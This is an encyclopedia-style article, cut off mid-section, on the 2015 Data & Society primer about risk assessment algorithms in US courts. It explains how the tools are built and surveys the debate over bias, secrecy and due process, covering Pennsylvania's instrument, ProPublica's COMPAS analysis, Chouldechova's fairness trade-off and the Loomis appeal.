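# "Courts and Predictive Algorithms": the 2015 primer by Angèle Christin, Alex Rosenblat and danah boyd

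## The primer and the tools it described

*Courts and Predictive Algorithms* is a short primer on risk assessment tools, the statistical methods that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. The research institute Data & Society published it on 27 October 2015. A tool turns a few recorded facts about a person, such as age and number of earlier convictions, into a score that a judge or probation officer may consider before deciding on release, sentence or supervision. The method is actuarial, meaning that it relies on statistics from many past cases, as insurance pricing does, rather than on an expert's judgment of the individual defendant. Angèle Christin, Alex Rosenblat and danah boyd, in *Data & Civil Rights* (2015), ranked the arrival of such methods among the most striking changes in criminal justice in thirty years.

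Christin, a sociologist, had observed how journalists in Paris and New York newsrooms dealt with algorithms since 2011, and in 2015 began to study criminal courts in the same way, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*. Rosenblat was a researcher at Data & Society, and boyd, who writes the name in lower case, had founded the institute. Both had helped write Rosenblat, Wikelius and colleagues' *Data & Civil Rights* (2014), a criminal justice primer for the previous year's conference.

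The 2015 primer was preparatory reading for the second conference in that series. According to Data & Society's *Data & Civil Rights* (2015), the conference took place at the Newseum, a journalism museum in Washington, on the day the primer came out. The co-hosts were the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy organisations, and Upturn, a group that works on technology and civil rights. Invited civil rights leaders, police representatives, companies selling the technology, activists, officials and researchers met in small groups under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not identify who said it. On 1 December the hosts released the primers along with workshop notes and videos. Data & Society's *A New Era of Policing and Justice* describes the primers as surveys of the research literature and the rhetoric around each technology,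 meant to give people who disagreed a common starting point. The courts primer is therefore a briefing and does not report an original experiment.

Data & Society's website lists the primer's date and authors and includes a summary, and the conference has its own online archive. A longer text, "Risk-Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System", is on the Vermont legislature's website. Christin alone signed this text, which she describes as a revision of the conference report. It includes counts of states and jurisdictions that the summary lacks, and its wording is hers, not that of all three authors.

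### Four places where courts use scores

The summary lists four areas: pretrial and bail, sentencing, probation and parole, and juvenile justice.

Soon after an arrest, a judge must choose between release, bail and jail for someone who has not been convicted. The Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, developed the best-known tool for these pretrial decisions, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to Christin's revised version, 21 jurisdictions use it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of large urban courts, states that most courts use pretrial tools of this kind, but it cites the 2015 primer for that claim, so it is weak evidence about current use.

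Christin treats the federal Sentencing Tables as a precursor to predictive tools in sentencing. These grids, which date from 1987, give a sentencing range in months based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal history. They contain no explicit forecast, but they convert a person's record into points. Pennsylvania went further with a 2010 law, Act 95, which required the state's Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk tool for judges. The commission published its first proposal in April 2015, six months before the conference, and four more followed. The instrument took effect on 1 July 2020, according to the commission's *Risk Assessment* page, and the statute was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

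Probation is supervision in the community instead of prison, and parole is supervised release before a prison term ends. Scores have a longer history in probation and parole. Christin counts one state using them in 1979 and 28 in 2004. The usual instrument is the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, or LSI-R, a proprietary questionnaire from the 1990s with roots in clinical psychology and criminology. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write in *Man and Machine* that it remains among the world's most widely used tools for sentencing and probation.

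Christin's example for juvenile justice is an instrument from the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a children's charity. Staff use it to decide whether a young person who has just come into custody should stay there.

### What goes into a score

The PSA has nine inputs and does not require an interview with the defendant. One input is the defendant's age at arrest. The other eight come from criminal and court records: whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, recent failures to appear in court, older failures to appear, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

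Virginia's pretrial tool overlaps with the PSA on charges, convictions and missed court dates. The version Virginia used in 2015 also added points for less than a year at the current address, an unsteady work history and past drug abuse. The LSI-R covers much more of a person's life. An interviewer fills in its 54 items from a conversation and the case file. The items concern the person's criminal record, schooling and work, money, family, housing, leisure, companions, alcohol and drug use, emotional state and attitudes to crime.

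The Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* sort assessments into four generations. The first is unaided professional judgment. The second is an actuarial score built from fixed facts, and the third adds circumstances that can change, such as employment or drug use, so that staff can see what to treat. The fourth also matches treatment to the person's learning style and strengths. The PSA is second-generation and the LSI-R third, with Virginia's tool somewhere between. The choice of tool depends partly on the job. Knowing that a client is out of work and drinks helps a probation officer plan a year of supervision, but it is mostly not useful to a magistrate who has a few minutes for a bail hearing.

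### How builders make a tool

Pennsylvania serves as the example because it documented its work unusually well. The commission that built its tool started with old cases whose outcomes it could look up. According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*, the commission studied 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, early enough to follow everyone for three years.

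The builders then had to decide what to predict. Databases record only the arrests and convictions that follow some crimes. Pruss (2023) recounts in *Ghosting the Machine* that Pennsylvania's commission switched from predicting rearrest to predicting reconviction after witnesses at public hearings objected that arrests are a poor measure of crime and partly reflect racial profiling. The state's rule now defines recidivism, or reoffending, narrowly as a new arrest in Pennsylvania within three years that leads to a conviction. Charges in other states and breaches of supervision conditions do not count.

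Selecting the variables took two passes. The commission first checked each candidate on its own against reoffending, and then put the candidates together in a logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the chance of reconviction, each x is a fact about the person, and each b is a weight the computer fits to the old cases. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of reconviction multiply when that fact is present and the others stay the same. Seven factors remained: age, gender, number of prior convictions, type of prior offences, type of current offence, multiple current convictions, and any juvenile adjudication.

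The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing did not rely on statistics alone. It left out race, and also county, which many commentators regarded as a proxy, or stand-in, for race because the two are correlated. It kept gender despite constitutional concerns, and its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) gives the reason. Women in the sample reoffended less than men (26 percent against 35), and dropping gender would have raised the share of women in the high-risk group from 7.9 to 14.0 percent while changing nothing for men.

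Courts do not want to work with logarithms, so builders usually convert the weights into small whole numbers that a clerk can add by hand. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the PSA's developers appear to have rounded the odds ratios to the nearest integer. The sum of these rounded ratios only approximates the original model, because the formula adds the b's but multiplies the odds ratios.

Cut-offs then determine which total scores count as "low" or "high". Pennsylvania's commission at one time chose them by weighing the people wrongly marked as high risk against those wrongly marked as low. It later voted for a fixed rule, one standard deviation below and above the average score, which made about 16 percent of people low risk, 68 percent typical and 16 percent high, with the high group starting at 10 points. An outside review by master's students at Carnegie Mellon University recommended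 starting it at 12. The commission worried that the change would leave very few people in the group and would replace a neutral statistical rule with a political one, but made it anyway. The high group fell to about 4 percent, although nobody's past or expected behaviour had changed. Setting a cut-off means deciding how many people a state is willing to wrongly mark as dangerous in order to catch a given number who are, a value judgment that cannot be derived from data.

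Finally, developers test the tool on the old cases or, better, on cases they didn't use to fit the weights. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, in which AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, clearly better than chance but far from perfect.

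AUC doesn't show how often a high-risk label is wrong, which matters to the person who receives it. The commission classified 45,852 people as low or high risk. Of the 22,914 labeled high risk, 52 percent reoffended; of the 22,938 labeled low risk, 15 percent did. The Carnegie Mellon students thought the high-risk label was wrong too often and advised the state to use only the low-risk one. The commission replied that the tool had labeled 77 percent of the people who reoffended as high risk and 64 percent of those who did not as low risk. Both sets of figures are correct and come from the same table. About a third of the whole group reoffended, so the high-risk label was informative, but it was wrong for nearly half the people who received it. The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were labeled high risk, was 36 percent.

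Christin's revised version contrasts the statistical route with a "consensus method", used for some forms, in which officials decide together, without data, which variables should count. The result can look just like an actuarial tool, with points and cut-offs, but it is based on what experienced people believe about risk, and nobody can know whether they are right until someone tests it on real cases.

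The word "algorithms" in the primer's title may also suggest something more advanced than courts have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most tools now in use are classical statistical formulas, not machine learning. Even COMPAS, the commercial tool at the centre of the later controversy, seems to work much like a simple weighted sum, judging by outside reconstructions. The one real exception Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found is a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that uses a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Simulations have given conflicting results on whether such methods predict crime any better. Where they don't, one possible reason is that the inputs (age, record, pending charges) are so few and simple that a flexible method has few hidden patterns to find.

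### A score worked through

Pennsylvania's scale runs from 0 to 18. People under 21 get 5 points for age and people over 49 get none. Men get 1 point for sex and women get none. The remaining points come from the criminal record and the current offence. A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to 11 is typical, and 12 or more is high risk. The points for record and offence in this table are made up for illustration; the rest follows the state's rules.

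| Person | Age | Gender | Record and offence | Total | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 20 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 13 | High |
| Man of 50 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 | Typical |
| Man of 20 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | Typical (high under the earlier cut-off of 10) |
| Woman of 50 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Low |

The two men with 7 points for their record differ only in age, which puts them in different categories. Nobody under 21 can be low risk, even with a clean record, because age alone brings their score to 5.

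Like Pennsylvania, the federal prison system relies on age to predict risk. Its tool, PATTERN, assigns 35 points for age to a man under 26 and none to a man over 60 on its general scale, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Male Risk Item Scoring* form. The medium-risk band for men runs from 31 to 43 points in the Bureau's *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*, so a young man's age alone would put him in that band.

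A Pennsylvania judge sees none of these numbers. An earlier design would have shown the score and how it compared with other offenders' scores, but the commission removed both after years of hostile testimony. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, the sentencing form now carries the note "Additional Information Recommended" for both low-risk and high-risk people, so a defendant who scored 2 gets the same note as one who scored 14. The commission makes no recommendation for people between the two risk groups. The additional information is usually a pre-sentence report, a probation officer's account of the offence and the offender, which might support an alternative to prison.

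## The case for risk scores and the case against them in 2015

The hostile testimony in Pennsylvania was part of a national argument, and by 2015 both sides had research to cite. Christin's revised version sets out both cases. The case for scores depends throughout on a comparison with judges who decide without them.

### The advocates' case

Courts make predictions even when they don't use an algorithm. A magistrate who sets bail is guessing what the defendant will do in the coming weeks. Mayson points out in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that police, judges and parole officers have long had to decide who is dangerous, and that the recent change is from intuition to statistics. An advocate can therefore defend a risk score that isn't very accurate, as long as it predicts better than the intuition it replaces.

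The main evidence that formulas predict more accurately than experts is a meta-analysis from 2000, in which the psychologist William Grove and colleagues pooled the results of 136 earlier comparisons, most of them from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They clearly won in somewhere between a third and a half of the comparisons, experts clearly won in a small minority, and the rest were close to ties. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which is a reason to doubt that judges can rely on their reading of a defendant's manner. But few of the comparisons concerned crime, and the tasks were as different as diagnosing illness and forecasting college grades, so the average is a poor guide to the size of the gain in a bail hearing.

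Advocates also expected scores to make judges more consistent. Two defendants with the same record get the same score in any courtroom, and supervisors or researchers can look up when a judge departs from it. In the 2014 *Criminal Justice Primer*, Rosenblat and colleagues took this hope seriously because the evidence of unequal treatment by people was so strong. They cited a federal investigation that found the juvenile court in Memphis consistently punished Black children more harshly than white children.

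Risk scores could also help courts decide whom to jail before trial. Researchers at the Arnold Foundation found that courts often held low-risk defendants until trial while releasing higher-risk defendants accused of violence. Money is part of the reason. A defendant who poses little danger may stay in jail because he can't afford bail or a lawyer to explain to the judge that he won't flee. A low score gives the judge a reason to release him even if no lawyer argues for it. The foundation also reported in 2013 that low-risk defendants who spent two or three days in jail were almost 40 percent more likely to be arrested again before trial than similar defendants released within 24 hours. If the jail time itself caused the difference, perhaps because people lost jobs or housing, then detaining low-risk defendants increases crime as well as causing hardship.

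Some critics of jails supported risk scores. According to Green (2018), several criminal defence organisations said in 2017 that concerns about racial bias should shape how courts use pretrial tools but should not deter courts from using them.

### The developers' results

By 2015 the organisations behind the tools were reporting favourable results. The Arnold Foundation announced that in the PSA's first six months in Kentucky, judges released slightly more defendants than before, while new crime among released defendants fell by nearly 15 percent. The Casey Foundation reported that the detention of youths of color fell by 46 percent at sites in its juvenile detention programme.

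Both figures compare a place before and after a reform, so they measure the tool's effect only if nothing else changed. That is doubtful in Kentucky. New arrests can fall because released defendants commit fewer crimes, but also because police make fewer arrests or because crime is falling everywhere. Kentucky had also used an earlier risk tool for years, so its figure compares two tools and does not measure the effect of introducing one for the first time.

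The Casey Foundation's figure is even harder to interpret. Its screening form was one part of a package that also included alternatives to detention and faster handling of cases, and youth arrests were falling across the country in the same period. A county that adopted the rest of the package without the form might have seen much the same decline. The foundation partly conceded that its figures could not prove what caused the decline.

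The 46 percent drop also does not, by itself, show racial fairness. Suppose a county detains 100 youths of color and 50 white youths, and both numbers fall by 46 percent, to 54 and 27. Far fewer youths of color are in custody, which is a gain for them, but they still make up two thirds of those detained.

A stronger test would randomly choose which judges receive scores, or compare counties that adopted a tool with similar counties that had not yet adopted one. Without such a comparison, the developers' numbers are consistent with either a large benefit or no benefit.

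### Starr's constitutional argument

The most developed legal attack came from the law professor Sonja Starr. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), she objected to sentencing tools that count demographic and economic facts against a defendant.

1. A sentence must rest on the individual defendant.
2. A risk score describes a group. If half the people with certain traits reoffended, that average does not reveal which half this defendant belongs to.
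3. The Supreme Court does not accept a statistical generalisation, even a true one, as an excuse for discrimination that the Constitution otherwise forbids.
4. So a state may not lengthen a sentence because the defendant is male or poor, however well those facts predict crime.

The claim about the Supreme Court is well supported on sex. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court considered an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state showed that police had arrested 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of women, but the Court struck the law down. For poverty, the closest case is *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), in which the Court held that a state may not imprison a person on probation merely because he cannot pay a fine. Georgia had argued that poverty made him more likely to return to crime, and the Court rejected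 that reason. But *Bearden* was about a fine, and courts do not usually treat the poor as a protected group, so Starr's argument is stronger for sex than for employment or income.

The contrast between groups and individuals is less convincing on its own. Every prediction about a person draws on what other people did. A judge who thinks "young men like this come back" is also applying a group average, a vaguer one that nobody has checked. If averages were never good enough, judges would have to stop considering future crime, and few critics in 2015 asked for that. The argument needs the further claim that some traits should not be used, and then it applies only to tools that use those traits. Starr accepts criminal history as a legitimate consideration, so the argument mostly doesn't apply to a tool like the PSA, which relies on age and court records.

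Starr also disputed the advocates' facts, arguing that the tools' predictions for individuals are very imprecise, that no strong evidence showed they outperform judges' informal predictions, and that less discriminatory tools would probably predict about as well. The claim about judges can be reconciled with the 2000 meta-analysis, despite the tension between them, because formulas can be more accurate on average across many fields without anyone having shown that a given sentencing form outperforms a given state's judges. Pennsylvania's later figures on gender count against the claim about less discriminatory tools, since a tool that ignores sex overstates the risk women pose.

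### Holder's warning and the Virginia case

Eric Holder, then US attorney general, brought similar objections to a wide audience in 2014. He worried that the scores "inadvertently undermine our efforts to ensure individualized and equal justice", as quoted in ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, and that they might widen disparities that were already too common. He was speaking of sentencing in particular, and objected to basing punishment on a defendant's education, economic background or neighbourhood. He asked the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, to study the scores. The commission did not launch a study, which ProPublica gives as a reason for doing its own.

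In Virginia, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued in a court brief that the state's sentencing tool was discriminatory because it counted personal traits, such as sex and employment, against defendants. The court replied that the tool was only advisory and had not determined anyone's sentence, since judges were free to ignore it.

That answer is only partly convincing. A prosecutor's recommendation is also advisory, yet a court would hardly accept a recommendation of extra prison time "because the defendant is a man". A judge's freedom to ignore a forbidden reason does little to excuse relying on it. The court's reasoning would be stronger if judges paid little attention to the scores in practice, but calling the scores advisory does not show whether they do. Wisconsin's highest court nevertheless relied on similar reasoning in the *Loomis* case a year after the primer.

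### "Race is not an input"

Advocates answered the charge of racial bias by saying that the tools do not ask about race. That is correct, but according to the proxy argument it doesn't matter, because other facts on the form carry much of the same information. Postal code is the obvious example in a segregated city, but criminal history is more troublesome. The law professor Bernard Harcourt argued that modern risk tools rely so heavily on criminal history, and that criminal history is so closely tied to race in the United States, that risk itself had become a proxy for race.

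In a hypothetical town of 800 white and 200 Black residents, one person in ten in each group carries illegal drugs. Police search more people in Black neighbourhoods, so they catch 40 percent of the Black carriers but only 20 percent of the white ones. As a result, 8 Black residents (4 percent) and 16 white residents (2 percent) have a record. If a risk tool adds points for a record, a Black resident is twice as likely to receive them, even though the tool does not use race and both groups carry drugs at the same rate. The usual test on old cases would not reveal this fault, because the same patrols produce the later arrests. People with records do get arrested again, so the tool looks accurate.

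Real figures suggest that something like this happens. Rosenblat and colleagues cite the law professor Frank Pasquale's observation that white people and minorities are about equally likely to possess drugs or guns, yet the great majority of people police stopped and frisked in New York City were minorities. They also give 2005 imprisonment rates of 412 per 100,000 white people, 742 per 100,000 Hispanic people and 2,290 per 100,000 Black people. They therefore qualified their praise of the PSA. Its developers had left out education, economic status and neighbourhood, but any tool that counts criminal history would still penalise communities of color.

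The advocates' reply therefore fails as a complete defence, but two considerations limit the harm the proxy does. First, the problem is worst for possession offences, which police find by choosing whom to search. Police usually learn of a robbery from the victim, so robbery records should follow actual behaviour more closely. Second, judges without a tool also read the criminal record, so a score makes racial disparity worse only if it gives that record more weight, or a more damaging kind of weight, than judges already did. Nobody had measured this well in 2015, and the argument over racial error rates began the following year with ProPublica's report.

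### Unequal tools, secret formulas and the purpose of punishment

Christin's revised version presses three further complaints that do not depend on race.

The first is about money. A well-funded state can build and test its own tool, as Pennsylvania did. A poor county is more likely to borrow one from elsewhere or settle for the consensus method. A borrowed tool may still rank people tolerably well, but a score of 10 might correspond to a 50 percent rate of reoffending in one place and 30 percent in another, where police make fewer arrests or defendants are older. Risk scores could then create a new inconsistency between counties, even though advocates promote them as a remedy for inconsistency between judges.

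Secrecy was another objection to risk scores. Companies treated the formulas of some tools as trade secrets, and the data behind the formulas were usually unavailable too. A defence lawyer who can't see the formula can't tell whether a clerk's mistake or an odd rule put a client in the high-risk group. A lawyer who has the formula can recalculate the score, but still needs the data to check whether the weights were right and whether the old cases included people like the client. Advocates' claim that scores were more accountable than intuition therefore held only where outsiders could inspect them. A judge's intuition is also hidden, but judges have to give reasons in open court, and lawyers can challenge those reasons on appeal.

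The most fundamental objection concerns the purpose of punishment. Criminal law traditionally justifies punishment in four ways: retribution gives offenders what they deserve, deterrence discourages others from offending, rehabilitation tries to change the offender, and incapacitation prevents crime by keeping the offender locked up. A forecast of reoffending bears mainly on incapacitation. Christin worries that a precise-looking number for one purpose will lead courts to neglect the others, which have no number.

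Retribution and incapacitation conflict most sharply over youth. Judges often treat a defendant's immaturity as a reason for leniency, because a 19-year-old is less to blame than a man of 40 who did the same thing. On an actuarial scale, youth adds points. Youth is therefore a reason for a shorter sentence under retribution and a longer one under incapacitation, but only the reason for the longer sentence is expressed as a number. Starr ran a randomised experiment with fictional cases, and the results suggested that scores lead people to give future crime more weight relative to everything else, in addition to replacing one forecast with another. Fictional cases are weak evidence about real courtrooms, but the finding is what we would expect if Christin's concern is right.

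Starr added that even when the aim is incapacitation, a judge choosing between probation and prison needs to know how each option would change the defendant's behaviour, which the tools do not estimate. Suppose a young burglar has a 40 percent chance of reoffending after probation, and a 50 percent chance if he spends a year in prison and loses his job. A judge might take his fairly high score as a reason for prison, although prison would make him more likely to reoffend after release. The objection seems right for a tool built only on age and record, but it is weaker against the LSI-R, whose questions about work, drinking and companions can at least help identify suitable treatment.

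### Earlier writing

Much of this was in print before October 2015. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) cites Harcourt's book *Against Prediction* (2007) for the history of predictive tools, which go back to the 1930s. Harcourt also attacked the assumption that accurate prediction must reduce crime. Total crime can rise even when every forecast is correct. If police concentrate on a high-crime group whose members have few legal ways to earn a living, those people may hardly change their behaviour, while people in the group police now neglect may offend more.

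Civil rights organisations came to the subject later and mostly through policing. Mayson, quoted in *Opening the Black Box*, called 2014 a "watershed" for discussions of race and algorithms. In September of that year, weeks after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, the firm that later became Upturn published *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* (Robinson and Yu 2014), a survey of technology and civil rights. Its criminal justice chapter covered predictive policing, surveillance equipment and body cameras. The survey mentioned parole boards as common users of prediction but did not discuss bail or sentencing scores.

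Two of Robinson and Yu's themes still apply to courts. They warned of an echo chamber, in which police detect more crime where they patrol more, then use the resulting statistics to decide where to patrol. They also described Chicago's "Heat List", a ranking of residents whom an algorithm rated as likely to be involved in violence. The city did not fully disclose what went into the ranking and refused a request for the names on it. Defendants given proprietary risk scores had much the same complaint about secrecy.

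The *Criminal Justice Primer*, published in October 2014, is the closest predecessor to "Courts and Predictive Algorithms." It already discussed Starr's objection, the proxy argument, the PSA, the point about criminal history and the concern that officials may hesitate to override a computer. But it covered these in a few pages alongside crime mapping, traffic stops and human trafficking, and it ended with a list of open questions, including whether to ban inputs such as education.

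The 2015 primer added little about bias to the work of Starr and Harcourt or to its own predecessor. Its contribution was to separate the courts from policing and to go through the four points where courts use scores, so that an objection to a sentencing form would not automatically count against a bail form. The revised version also compares rich and poor jurisdictions and counts how many places used each tool. Someone deciding whether to buy a tool would need these details, which the constitutional argument had mostly left out.

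## Racial bias, secrecy and due process after ProPublica's COMPAS report

Within nine months of the primer's release, the dispute over risk scores had reached the White House, a national newsroom and a state supreme court. The White House acted first, publishing a report on big data and civil rights on 4 May 2016. Criminal justice was one of its four case studies, alongside lending, employment and higher education, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016). Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination* sorts the report's concerns into faulty inputs and the inner workings of algorithms, which correspond roughly to the proxy and secrecy arguments of 2015. According to the White House announcement, which Schneier quotes in *White House Report on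 Big Data Discrimination*, the report was meant to identify problems and prompt research, not to offer remedies. Both the report and the primer were surveys, and neither counted a tool's mistakes by race in a real court system.

### ProPublica's figures

ProPublica published such a count on 23 May, with its article "Machine Bias". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, when the county mainly used the tool, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

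COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies were more interested in those scores than in low ones. The error analysis covered 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, 6,150 of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
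|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders scored low) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scored medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who reoffended, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. The gap does not depend on counting medium scores as predictions of crime, which some critics thought unfair. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, so the ratio between them grew.

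The separate score for violent crime had the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. It also predicted poorly overall, since only a fifth of the people it marked as medium or high risk were arrested for a violent crime within the next two years.

ProPublica also compared defendants with the same age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of charge and later reoffending. Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. The comparison left out facts that COMPAS uses, which weakens it as evidence of bias. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and employment. If Black defendants in Broward County were more often out of work, the formula could produce the gap without any information about race. That would be the proxy problem, but the figure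 doesn't show whether it or something else caused the gap.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because the data have faults. ProPublica checked 400 matches between scores and court records and found errors in just under 4 percent. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) reported another important error in how ProPublica had built its two-year datasets, which many researchers had since reused.

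### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe rejected the finding of racial bias. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, the company argued that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignored the different reoffending rates of Black and white defendants. It preferred to test for predictive parity, which requires that people marked high risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. By ProPublica's own count, those rates were close, at 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

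Two other results from ProPublica's analysis support Northpointe. COMPAS ranked two defendants of the same race in the right order about 62 percent of the time, whether they were Black or white. Black defendants with low scores also reoffended more often than white defendants with low scores, 35 percent against 29 percent. If the scores had exaggerated Black defendants' chance of being arrested again, those with low scores should have reoffended less often than their white counterparts.

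Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's method, pointing out that one of ProPublica's models included people with less than two years of follow-up and showed lower accuracy. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that this model took time into account, so it could properly include those people. But most of the disagreement was about which error to count. Hamilton (2019) treats that choice as one of the strategies each side used to win the argument.

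### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and asked how many had been marked as risky. Northpointe started with the people marked as risky and asked how many reoffended. These are different fractions of the same table. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected them with a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

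Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people marked high risk who reoffend, so predictive parity means equal PPV across groups. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders marked low risk, and FPR is the false positive rate.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool correctly marks Np × (1 − FNR) of them as high risk. For each correct high-risk label, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly marked as high risk. Dividing that number by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

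Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A and 30 percent of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Reoffenders marked high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Others wrongly marked high risk | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

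A high-risk label is right 60 percent of the time in both groups, and the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the label as such a person in the other group. This difference comes entirely from the groups' different rates of reoffending, and it arises even if the formula leaves out race and uses the same cut-off for everyone. In Broward County, those rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

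A developer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making the tool worse in another way. Bringing group A down to 17 percent while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean missing about 371 of its 500 reoffenders, where the original tool missed 200. Raising group B to 40 percent would mean wrongly labelling 280 of its members high-risk, and only 39 percent of the group's high-risk labels would then be correct. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes. Chouldechova discusses closely related results that other researchers reached at the same time.

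Unequal error rates do not prove that Northpointe built a defective tool, since any tool with predictive parity would have had them in Broward County. They can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone marked high risk gets a longer sentence. If the label added a year, ProPublica's error rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants. If a high score instead brought help, such as drug treatment or a job programme, Black defendants would get more of that help under the same error rates. The primer's separation of sentencing from probation matters here, because an error that adds a year in prison at sentencing might lead only to an unneeded appointment on probation.

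Neither measure detects differences in policing, because these data count reoffending only when it leads to an arrest. If half the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, but police catch 80 percent of the offenders in one group and 60 percent in the other, the recorded rates will be 40 and 30 percent, even though behaviour was the same. If 48 percent of the people marked high risk in each group are arrested again, the tool appears to have perfect predictive parity. But at those arrest rates, 60 percent of the people marked high risk in the more heavily policed group actually reoffended, compared with 80 percent in the other, so the tool is harsher on the first group. Northpointe's defence therefore depends on arrests measuring crime about equally well for both races, which ProPublica's data could not test.

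### Accuracy in other studies

ProPublica examined only one tool, COMPAS, in one place, Broward County. Before its report, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp had studied about 34,000 federal offenders scored with a different tool, used for supervision after conviction. Black offenders had higher scores on average, but the researchers concluded that bias did not explain the difference.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review cites a survey of nine sentencing tools in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.42, worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. An older analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found an average of 0.66 for crime in general and 0.72 for violent crime. The tools can predict, but their results vary so much that a court can't assume a tool will work as well locally as it did in its developer's study.

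Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of 11 studies of pretrial tools. Accuracy was generally similar across racial and ethnic groups, though three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of color. They add that this finding rests on predictive parity, the measure researchers in the field usually report, and that comparing false positive rates might have given a different result. The review therefore covers the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, but mostly leaves open ProPublica's concern that false positive rates differ by race. Few studies check whether people given a 10 percent chance of reoffending go on to reoffend about 10 percent of the time.

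### Eric Loomis's appeal

Seven weeks after "Machine Bias", the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) on whether a judge could use COMPAS at sentencing. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The accompanying document included a warning that scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge gave the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record as reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

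His lawyer, Michael Rosenberg, filed the *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* in December 2015, about five weeks after the primer appeared. He argued that the scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

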